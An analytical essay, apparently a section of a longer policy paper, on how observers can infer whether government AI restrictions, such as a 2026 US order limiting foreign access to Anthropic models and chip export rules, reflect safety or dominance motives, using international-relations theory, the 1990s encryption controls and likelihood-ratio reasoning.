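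### Which steps followed the danger

The government acted within a day of hearing about a possible danger, which fits a safety motive. But the evidence was thin. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. In one case Fable had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later thought Amazon's document was misleading.

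The government didn't restrict the weaker models. An administration official told Axios that they were less capable than Mythos and so were not a national security threat. This is a fair reason if officials feared what the bypass might unlock next, but not if they feared only what Amazon had demonstrated, because the weaker models could already do that.

The ban on foreigners didn't match who was dangerous. It excluded a French engineer who was defending a hospital but not an American criminal. Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, still rejects the European charge that Washington had aimed a "kill switch" at its allies. He points out that the government first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model from everyone, including Americans. It probably had no legal power to order this directly, and export controls, the strongest tool available, apply only to foreigners. Lutnick's reported answer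 to Amodei supports Christakis. Lutnick apparently wasn't disappointed by the shutdown, but he would have been if the government had wanted to keep the models for Americans.

Officials may also have worried about foreigners in particular. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) mentions reported concerns about unauthorized Chinese access, and the letter named Chinese and Russian military intelligence as possible users. But Anthropic was already blocking users in hostile countries, and spies who had evaded that block could presumably have evaded a stricter ban too.

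Differences in danger partly explain the exemption of June 26. Mythos had fewer safeguards than Fable but came back first. It was for vetted users, so the check on who they were could replace some of the safeguards, and Amazon's bypass concerned Fable. Fear of the bypass doesn't explain why every exempted organization was American. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) had reported on June 1 that the European Union's cybersecurity agency was about to join Project Glasswing. After the exemption, a French engineer could use Mythos if she worked for an exempted American company but not for that agency.

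American officials may have found American organizations easier to vet in two weeks, or may have cared more about protecting them. Caring mainly about harm to one's own country doesn't fully meet the definition of a safety motive used here, but it could lead an official to protect American power stations first without any wish for dominance.

The department allowed Fable's worldwide release once Anthropic had fixed the bypass, which is evidence against a dominance motive. An official who wanted to keep foreign companies behind could have kept withholding the model on the grounds that no safeguard is perfect. The department also hadn't decided that AI was harmless. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons on the same day the order ended.

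But if the bypass was never very dangerous, fixing it can't have reduced the danger much, and something else may have satisfied the government. Lutnick's letter also mentioned Anthropic's promises to cooperate on protocols for future models and to report malicious activity. Anthropic also offered government testers early access, staff and computing power. An official who feared AI would want all of this, but so would one who wanted more control over a company that had been quarrelling with the administration for months. A source told Axios that the government would never have stepped in if Anthropic had taken the warning seriously. Another person said that, as a result, companies "will not screw with the White House".

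### After the order ended

Allies did not regain all their access on July 1. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the European Commission was still hoping for access to Mythos through Project Glasswing and was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. Omran Sharaf, a United Arab Emirates foreign ministry official, asked that trusted partners help design such controls, "rather than having something that gets imposed". Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government before giving Mythos to more partners, although no export rule now required it to.

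A researcher could easily miss this, because Digital Policy Alert, a database of government measures, correctly lists the order as revoked on June 30. But a restriction can continue through an understanding between a government and a company, which the Federal Register doesn't publish. To know whether a restriction has outlasted the danger, researchers need to check who can use the model as well as which rules are in force.

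Lutnick also reserved the right to bring the controls back. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that other countries can no longer treat losing access to frontier AI as a theoretical risk, since it happened to businesses and governments in allied countries without warning or any remedy under their contracts. They recommend negotiating guarantees of access and keeping open models in reserve. Some open models come from China, and the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that the best Chinese models could do most of what Fable 5 does. An American official who wanted dominance would have had reason to regret the order, because it encouraged customers to look for suppliers that Washington can't control.

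The chip rule and the June order are hard to attribute to one motive. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security said it might allow sales to China of chips it had blocked since 2022, and in June its parent department kept Canadians from using an American chatbot. Christakis quotes a former US official who called the combination "absurd". CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reports a similar complaint by Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under George W. Bush, that the bureau that had stopped Fable was letting high-end chips go to China "in exchange for a cut of the take". An official who feared China would be strict about the chips, and one who wanted to dominate allies would keep Mythos and Fable for American companies for longer than 18 days. Officials who dealt with each problem as it came up, and wanted different things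 each time, could have done both.

### The encryption controls

The United States has given up an export control on software before. In the 1990s, as Christakis mentions, it restricted exports of strong encryption but let Americans use it freely at home. American intelligence agencies wanted to read foreign messages, and strong encryption would have prevented that.

For much of the 1990s, US companies could easily get permission to export encryption only if its keys were no more than 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, which a computer can try one after another. In 1995 a French student broke one in about eight days, using machines at the institutes where he worked. The government later allowed 56-bit keys, which have about 65,000 times as many possible values. In January 2000 it let companies sell encryption of almost any strength to most private customers abroad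 after a technical review.

By then the controls had largely stopped working. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, had written a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, which soon spread around the world over the internet. Foreign companies sold strong encryption too, and American companies complained that they were losing customers to them. The agencies still wanted to read foreign messages, so the danger, as they saw it, remained.

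This is the case in the table where officials with either motive would drop the ban. An official who cared only about security had little left to protect, and one who cared about America's lead in software wanted the sales. The relaxation therefore doesn't reveal which motive was behind the controls, though it does show that Washington can relax a restriction once the technology has spread.

The United States took almost nine years after the release of PGP to loosen its export controls on encryption, though. A careful spy or terrorist could get strong encryption early in that period, but most people abroad used whatever came with their web browser, and the exported version used weak keys. So the controls failed first against the people who most worried the agencies, while they continued to expose ordinary customers. In 2015, years after the rule had ended, researchers found that many websites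 still accepted the weak keys, which let attackers read connections that users thought were secure.

Controls on AI models could fail in the same way, because anyone can copy an open model. If open models catch up with Fable, barring foreigners from Fable will no longer protect anyone. Chips are different because each one has to be made in a factory. The H200 decision would resemble the end of the encryption controls only if Chinese companies could already get enough equally good chips elsewhere. Beijing's refusal to buy the H200 doesn't show that they could, because a government may accept worse chips for a while to build up its own industry.

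### Elections, lobbyists and bargains

These comparisons work best when the same people reconsider the same rule, but presidents change. Biden's officials wrote the rules from October 2022 to January 2025, and Trump's loosened some of them. A new official may drop a ban because her w differs from her predecessor's, not because the danger has changed. Sargent's comparison across a change of monetary policy likewise needed everything else to stay the same. Comparing decisions by one administration is safer. The Trump administration reversed itself on the H20 between April and August 2025, and a change of government can't explain that reversal.

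Lobbying can loosen a restriction. Nvidia stood to earn billions from selling its H20 chip, so it had a strong reason to keep asking for permission. Chatham House reports that lobbying also weakened Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, which asked companies to submit models voluntarily for safety tests before release. The testing period reportedly fell from 90 days to 30. If a government loosens a rule after lobbying, without learning anything new about the danger, safety can't have been its overriding concern, and neither can dominance if the rule was holding back a rival. The change is therefore mostly evidence that the government also cared about something else.

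A restriction can also change because of a bargain with the rival. Triolo describes how Beijing began to require licences for exports of seven rare earths and their magnets on April 4, 2025. In October China extended its controls and then suspended the extension, and Washington suspended its Affiliates Rule, which had applied Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. Someone who feared the Chinese army might have been especially quick to compromise, because all American missile guidance systems contain such magnets. In the invented example, retaliation raised the cost of the ban from 2 to 7, and every official gave it up.

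An observer can sometimes tell that a restriction was lifted because of a bargain by what happens when the bargain ends. If the United States found another source of magnets and restored the Affiliates Rule the next month, officials had presumably wanted the rule all along rather than lost interest in it, though its return wouldn't show why they wanted it.

Governments could make such evidence much clearer by announcing in advance what would lead them to tighten or lift a restriction. In his letter of June 26, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick instead wrote that he could change the licence requirements "should circumstances change", without specifying which circumstances.

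Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale for rating bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how much a bypass adds to what people can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker would need, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's bypass would have scored low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests were right. The companies drafting the scale are incumbents with their own models to protect, so an independent body would have to do the scoring. If the Commerce Department agreed to act once a bypass reached a published score, and then shut down one company's model over a bypass it tolerated in another's, outsiders could see that it was reacting to something besides the danger.

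## How much confidence can these signs support?

Political scientists still disagree about how well states can judge each other's motives, a problem much older than AI. If the pessimists are right, an outsider could carefully study an AI restriction's scope, targets and history and still have little reason to be confident about the motive behind it.

### Can one state read another?

Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, argued that neither a great power's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to its intentions, by which he means its plans to threaten or use force over the medium to long term. Even in a democracy, only a handful of people know these plans, and they can lie about them. Other states have to rely on indirect clues, which he discusses in a Belfer Center policy brief, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*.

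Rosato says historians still disagree, even with the archives open to them, about whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union wanted security or hegemony. Knowing the answer might not show whether a state will be peaceful. Some scholars think a state that only wants security will be, but it can seek security by eliminating its rivals. Rosato also doubts that shared ideology is a reliable sign of peaceful intentions, because Germany fought four other great powers in the First World War and he counts all five as liberal. Elected leaders may answer to a peaceful public, but they know more about foreign affairs than voters do and can use that knowledge to get their way.

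He finds behaviour no more helpful. Deep arms cuts would leave a state exposed, so great powers rarely make them. Buying only defensive weapons would be a clearer sign if states could agree on which weapons were defensive, but they failed to at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932. International institutions can't force their most powerful members to obey the rules. Past conduct is a good guide only if the same leader has the same goals in the same circumstances. Aggressors also have a reason to look peaceful, and peaceful states have a reason to look aggressive to deter attack. Even a correct reading of a state's current plans could be out of date after the next change of leader.

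A year later the same journal published replies by Charles Glaser, Andrew Kydd, Mark Haas and John Owen, under the title *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2015). Haas and Owen had written about how a state's ideology and institutions affect whether others trust it. Glaser and Kydd had developed the case for inferring intentions from behaviour, which *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) contrasts with Rosato's. Benign and hostile states both suffer if someone exploits their cooperation, but only the hostile state wants to exploit the other side, and it gives up that chance when it cooperates. There should therefore be some gestures that a benign state would risk and a hostile one would refuse.

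Kydd turned this into a game in which two states choose twice whether to cooperate. In the version Yoder and Haynes use, a benign state gets 2 in the second round if both cooperate, 1 if it exploits the other, −1 if the other exploits it, and 0 if neither cooperates. A hostile state gets 2 for exploiting the other and only 1 if both cooperate. First-round payoffs are the same numbers multiplied by α, which measures how much is at stake. The chance that the other state is benign is t.

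Suppose benign states cooperate in the first round, hostile ones don't, and everyone judges the other side accordingly. A hostile state that doesn't cooperate expects 2αt. If it pretends to be benign, it expects t(α + 2) − (1 − t)α, because it can then exploit a trusting partner in the second round. It gains nothing by pretending if α is at least 2t. By the same kind of calculation, when t is below 1/2, a benign state will risk cooperating if α is at most 2t/(1 − 2t). If t is 20%, the first round has to matter between 40% and 67% as much as the second. If t is 10%, it has to matter between 20% and 25% as much. Kydd replies to the pessimists that such a range always exists, however little the states trust each other. But it narrows quickly as trust falls, which leaves little room for error between the states that most need a convincing gesture.

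Yoder and Haynes had people play this game in a laboratory. As Kydd predicted, benign players recognised each other best when the first-round stakes were neither very low nor very high. But they cooperated far less often than the model predicts and stayed quite uncertain even after the best signals. Players who started with less trust also did worse, which Kydd says shouldn't happen if the stakes are right.

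Rosato has since extended his argument in *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021). In the chapter *Against Optimism*, he rejects declarations, interests and actions as evidence of intentions, and denies that several weak clues can add up to a dependable one. He also examines five periods in which great powers supposedly trusted each other, such as Britain and the United States around 1900, and concludes that they remained acutely uncertain and competed for security. Irfan (2023), in *Sebastian Rosato, Intentions in Great Power Politics*, is mostly persuaded. But he points out that, on Rosato's own account, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped competing because they had run short of resources. He also wonders whether states can have intentions, as individuals do.

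### From armies to export rules

Rosato's point about security applies to AI almost unchanged. An official who sincerely fears Chinese AI may want the largest possible lead, so outsiders who knew she was sincere still couldn't predict that her policy would be moderate. His comparison of weapons also applies, since a chip is no easier to label as defensive than a warship is.

Even if India knew the motives of today's officials in Washington, it couldn't tell whether their successors would keep the promise of access. A government can also change its conduct without changing its goals. A letter in *The Challenge of Studying What China Wants* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about Beijing, which has taken more risks as its capabilities have grown, even if its goals are the same. Washington might likewise tighten its controls just because it has found better ways to enforce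 them.

His argument about arms cuts applies less well to AI restrictions. Even a benign state hesitates to disarm, because it may get invaded. But Washington could let a Polish bank buy more chips, or publish the conditions for lifting a rule, without taking a comparable risk. A sincere government can safely make many such gestures, so it is fair to ask why it hasn't. The argument applies better when the gesture is selling advanced chips to China, because people who fear the Chinese army would regard that as a kind of disarmament.

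Judging why a government adopted a rule is also easier in one respect than predicting what it will do next. The rule has a text, exporters know how officials apply it, and the next election can't change why officials wrote it. But because the answer is about the past, it is less useful to a late entrant, who mostly wants to know what the government will do next.

Official statements may be better evidence of motive than Rosato allows. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager (2010) modelled a crisis in which a threatened state can back down, refuse to, or respond in other ways, such as building up its forces or looking for new allies. In his model, even statements that carry no penalty in themselves can change what others believe about a state's intentions. With AI, officials who talk openly about dominance could give their customers a reason to look for other suppliers. An admission of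 that motive would then be better evidence than a denial, which every government has a reason to issue. The admission would be weaker evidence if voters or a president reward such talk.

### What observers actually look at

People may not use good evidence even when it exists. Keren Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) compares how political leaders and intelligence services judged the same adversaries. It covers British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War and American views of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term. Yarhi-Milo read more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials.

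She tested three accounts of what observers rely on. The first is that they watch the adversary's military strength. The second is that they watch costly actions, such as signing an arms treaty or invading a neighbour. The third is that they attend selectively, with leaders relying on their own theories and on vivid impressions, especially from meeting the other side's leaders, while intelligence services rely on what they measure best. To decide between them, she checked whether assessments changed when each kind of evidence did, and which evidence people cited when explaining their views.

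The cases fitted selective attention best. Observers had many costly Soviet actions to interpret during the Carter years. The Soviet Union intervened in 26 conflicts between 1975 and 1980, signed the SALT II arms treaty in June 1979 and invaded Afghanistan that December. Yarhi-Milo finds that Carter, his national security adviser and his secretary of state each judged Soviet intentions largely by their own prior beliefs, while the intelligence services focused on Soviet forces.

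She doesn't ask who was right, because that would require knowing what Soviet and German leaders really intended. Her observers were all Western democracies judging dictatorships, so her results may not describe how Beijing judges Washington. But people who study AI restrictions could easily share the habit of relying on what they can measure. A trade lawyer will see the wording of a rule, and an analyst with a database will count additions to the Entity List. Neither will easily notice an unwritten understanding between a company and the White House.

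Nuclear technology is a closer match for chips, because a plant that enriches uranium can supply power stations or bombs. In a conference paper, *How Leaders Assess Intentions Under Uncertainty*, Fuhrmann (2015) studied states that had an enrichment or plutonium-extraction plant between 1945 and 2000 but had not openly tested a bomb. He paired each state with its neighbours and the major powers, and asked what made those other countries more likely to start a military dispute with it. Three signals should have mattered because they were costly: publicly promising to build a bomb, ratifying the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and investing heavily in nuclear energy.

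None of the three had a statistically significant effect once Fuhrmann allowed for other influences, such as distance, military power and earlier conflicts. Before that adjustment, all three appeared to matter. States that promised to build a bomb were about twice as likely to become targets, and those that had ratified the treaty were about 40% less likely. The leader's past still had a significant effect after the adjustment, with the chance of a dispute 67% higher if the leader had once taken part in a rebellion. Fuhrmann suggests that foreign governments expect former rebels to break rules.

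This evidence about perceptions is indirect, since Fuhrmann observed disputes and inferred beliefs from them. A government may believe that its neighbour wants a bomb and still decide not to threaten it. His coding choices also affected the results. When he looked only at attacks on nuclear plants, or serious plans for them, the rebel effect became statistically significant only after he widened the sample to bring back cases such as Israel's plans against Pakistan. Suspicion of former rebels may be justified, because other research finds that they behave more aggressively on average.

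Among states that were already rivals, the leader's past no longer mattered, and the costly signals still had no detectable effect. Fuhrmann thinks rivals may ignore everything except the rivalry. The United States and China are also rivals, so if this holds for AI, an American concession that would reassure France might not reassure China.

People judge AI restrictions by who is behind them. Jason Matheny's research on existential risk and David Sacks's investments are legitimate evidence about the two men, but much weaker evidence about the other officials who had to agree to a restriction.

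### Adding up the signs

The usual way to combine several signs is with likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. The figures in this example are invented.

Suppose a government restricts exports of a powerful AI model, and an observer starts with even odds between a safety motive and a dominance motive. The rule lets foreign buyers qualify by passing a security inspection. If 60% of safety-minded governments would include such a clause but only 20% of dominance-minded ones would, the clause has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of safety. The rule also exempts a weaker model that foreign start-ups depend on, which has a ratio of 2. The minister also gives a speech about the dangers of AI, but almost any minister would do that, so its ratio is only 1.2.

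If the three signs are independent of each other once we know the motive, the observer can multiply their ratios. The odds become 3 × 2 × 1.2 = 7.2 to 1 in favour of safety, which is a probability of 7.2/8.2, or 88%.

But perhaps one adviser wrote both clauses, and any government that listened to him about inspections would also have accepted his exemption. Then the exemption adds nothing to what the observer learned about the adviser from the inspection clause, and the odds are only 3 × 1.2 = 3.6 to 1, or 78%. Many features of real restrictions share causes. The Bureau of Industry and Security copied a chip threshold, a country list or a definition from one rule into the next, and someone who counts each appearance as a new sign of the bureau's motive will be too confident.

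Weak clues can in principle add up to a dependable one, contrary to Rosato's claim, but only for an observer who knows how they are connected, and outsiders usually don't. Twenty independent clues with a ratio of 1.2 each would give odds of about 38 to 1, or 97%. If the twenty clues came from only four causes, the odds would be about 2 to 1, or 67%.

The starting odds also matter. After seeing the same three independent signs, someone who began at 4 to 1 for dominance would finish at 7.2 to 4 for safety, or 64%, while someone who began at 4 to 1 for safety would finish at 97%. Both have reasoned correctly but still disagree, though less than before. The ratios are also guesses, because nobody has a sample of governments with known motives in which to count how many would offer inspections. A careful observer would therefore try a range of ratios and see how much the answer changed.

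The confidence an observer needs depends on the decision. Suppose a ministry can pay 10 for a backup to an American model, and would lose 100 if access ended and it had no backup. It should buy the backup if the chance of losing access is above 10%. Even if the ministry were 88% confident that the motive was safety, and certain that only a dominance-minded supplier would cut it off, it might still want the backup, because the remaining 12% chance of a dominance motive is above that threshold. An agreement to share test results might be worth signing at only 40% confidence in a safety motive, because it would do the ministry little harm if the Americans turned out to be insincere.

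### When both motives are at work

In the example, the observer had to choose between two pure motives, but most restrictions have both behind them. It is better to estimate w, the weight given to safety relative to the lead. For a coalition, w would be the weight of a single imagined official whose choices matched the coalition's, which is one way to set aside Irfan's doubt about whether states have minds.

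Suppose the observer thinks w is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. Suppose also that, compared with when w is 0.2, the three signs together are 2.7 times as probable if w is 0.5 and 7.2 times as probable if w is 0.8.

| Safety weight w | Probability before | How probable the signs are, compared with w = 0.2 | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 33% | 1 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 2.7 | 25% |
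| 0.8 | 33% | 7.2 | 66% |

The average estimate of w rises from 0.5 to 0.67. This is a much more modest conclusion than 88% confidence in a safety motive, although the evidence is just as strong. There is still about a one in three chance that the government cares at least as much about its lead as about safety. The estimate also can't distinguish wanting the lead from believing that a rival's lead is itself dangerous.

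Anyone who reports such an estimate should give the whole range. "Probably above a half, and quite possibly not by much" is less striking than "sincere" or "pretext", but it fits the evidence better.

### Copying the features that observers check

These calculations assume that governments don't know which features observers are looking for. In the invented example, 60% of safety-minded governments and 20% of dominance-minded ones offered inspections. Suppose governments learn that inspections win trust, and half of the dominance-minded ones that would not have offered them now do. Then 60% of each kind offer inspections, the ratio of the two rates falls from 3 to 1, and an offer no longer helps observers tell the two kinds apart.

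The same thing happens in Kydd's game when the first-round stakes are too low. A hostile state cooperates over something small so it can exploit its partner later, when more is at stake. An AI company could similarly publish a safety framework, fund some research and support a law that barely affects it, while keeping everything its lead depends on.

Observers can guard against false signs by giving most weight to features that a dominance-seeker couldn't copy without giving up some dominance. A government gives up little dominance by including an inspection clause if no foreign competitor ever passes, so observers should count how many applicants it approves and how many of those compete with its own companies. By this standard, Anthropic's delay to its next model was harder to copy than Amodei's essays.

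Actors with safety motives can also appear to seek dominance. Rosato notes that peaceful states sometimes act tough, and an official who fears accidents may talk about beating China to get a budget through Congress. Discounting only the signs of safety motives would therefore bias the estimate towards dominance.

### Seeing what one expects

Yarhi-Milo describes how hawkish officials can explain away even a costly concession by deciding that the adversary is trying to deceive them or needed to save money anyway. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) likewise questions the common assumption that costly signals need no interpretation. Friendly observers can misread a signal too. A commentary on AI in The Japan Times (2023) warns that a government's restraint in a crisis could look to others like abandonment.

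Observers can attribute the end of the June 2026 order to either the fixed bypass or Anthropic's new obedience. If the Commerce Department had kept the order in place, the same people could have called that prudence or domination.

The best precaution is to write down predictions before the restrictor's next decision. Suppose a French laboratory that competes with American ones has applied for chips and has excellent security. An observer might put the probability that the Commerce Department approves the sale at 90% if it mainly wants safety and 60% if it mainly wants dominance. Approval would then favour safety by 1.5 to 1, and refusal would favour dominance by 4 to 1. With this written down, she can't later decide that approval was a trick. If her figures imply that both outcomes favour the same motive, she has made a mistake, because approval and refusal can't both be more likely under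 one motive than under the other.

It may also help to have several people judge a rule's motive from a description of its scope, exemptions and conditions before they learn which country wrote it. Well-known rules would be hard to disguise, but the exercise would work for obscure provisions, which are often more revealing.

### Accusers with something to gain

Beijing has reason to call the American controls a pretext whether or not they are, because the accusation wins it support in capped or excluded countries and it would like to buy the chips. If it would make the accusation with 95% probability when the controls were a pretext and 90% when they weren't, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.06, so the accusation would be very weak evidence of a pretext. Similarly, it is weak evidence when a company accuses its competitor of regulatory capture, or when an American official says that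 Chinese support for open models is only a way to undercut American prices.

An accuser can support a bad accusation with good evidence by choosing what to present. If a rule has ten features that suggest dominance and ten that suggest safety, an accuser can list only the first ten without saying anything false, and the rule's defender can list only the other ten. Observers should therefore decide which features to examine before reading either side's case, and then look for any that both sides left out.

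They can also give more weight to people whose conclusions go against their own interests or loyalties. For example, Christakis, who teaches in France, rejected the European charge of a "kill switch", and Padilla, the former American export official, criticised the fee on chip sales. Both could still be wrong, but their conclusions are less likely to come from self-interest or loyalty.

Accusers who want outsiders to believe them could say in advance what conduct would make them withdraw the charge. They could also apply their tests to their own government's restrictions. For example, a Chinese official who thinks overly broad chip rules reveal a wish to dominate should be willing to say which rare earths pose a military danger, and why Beijing's licence rules also cover those that don't.
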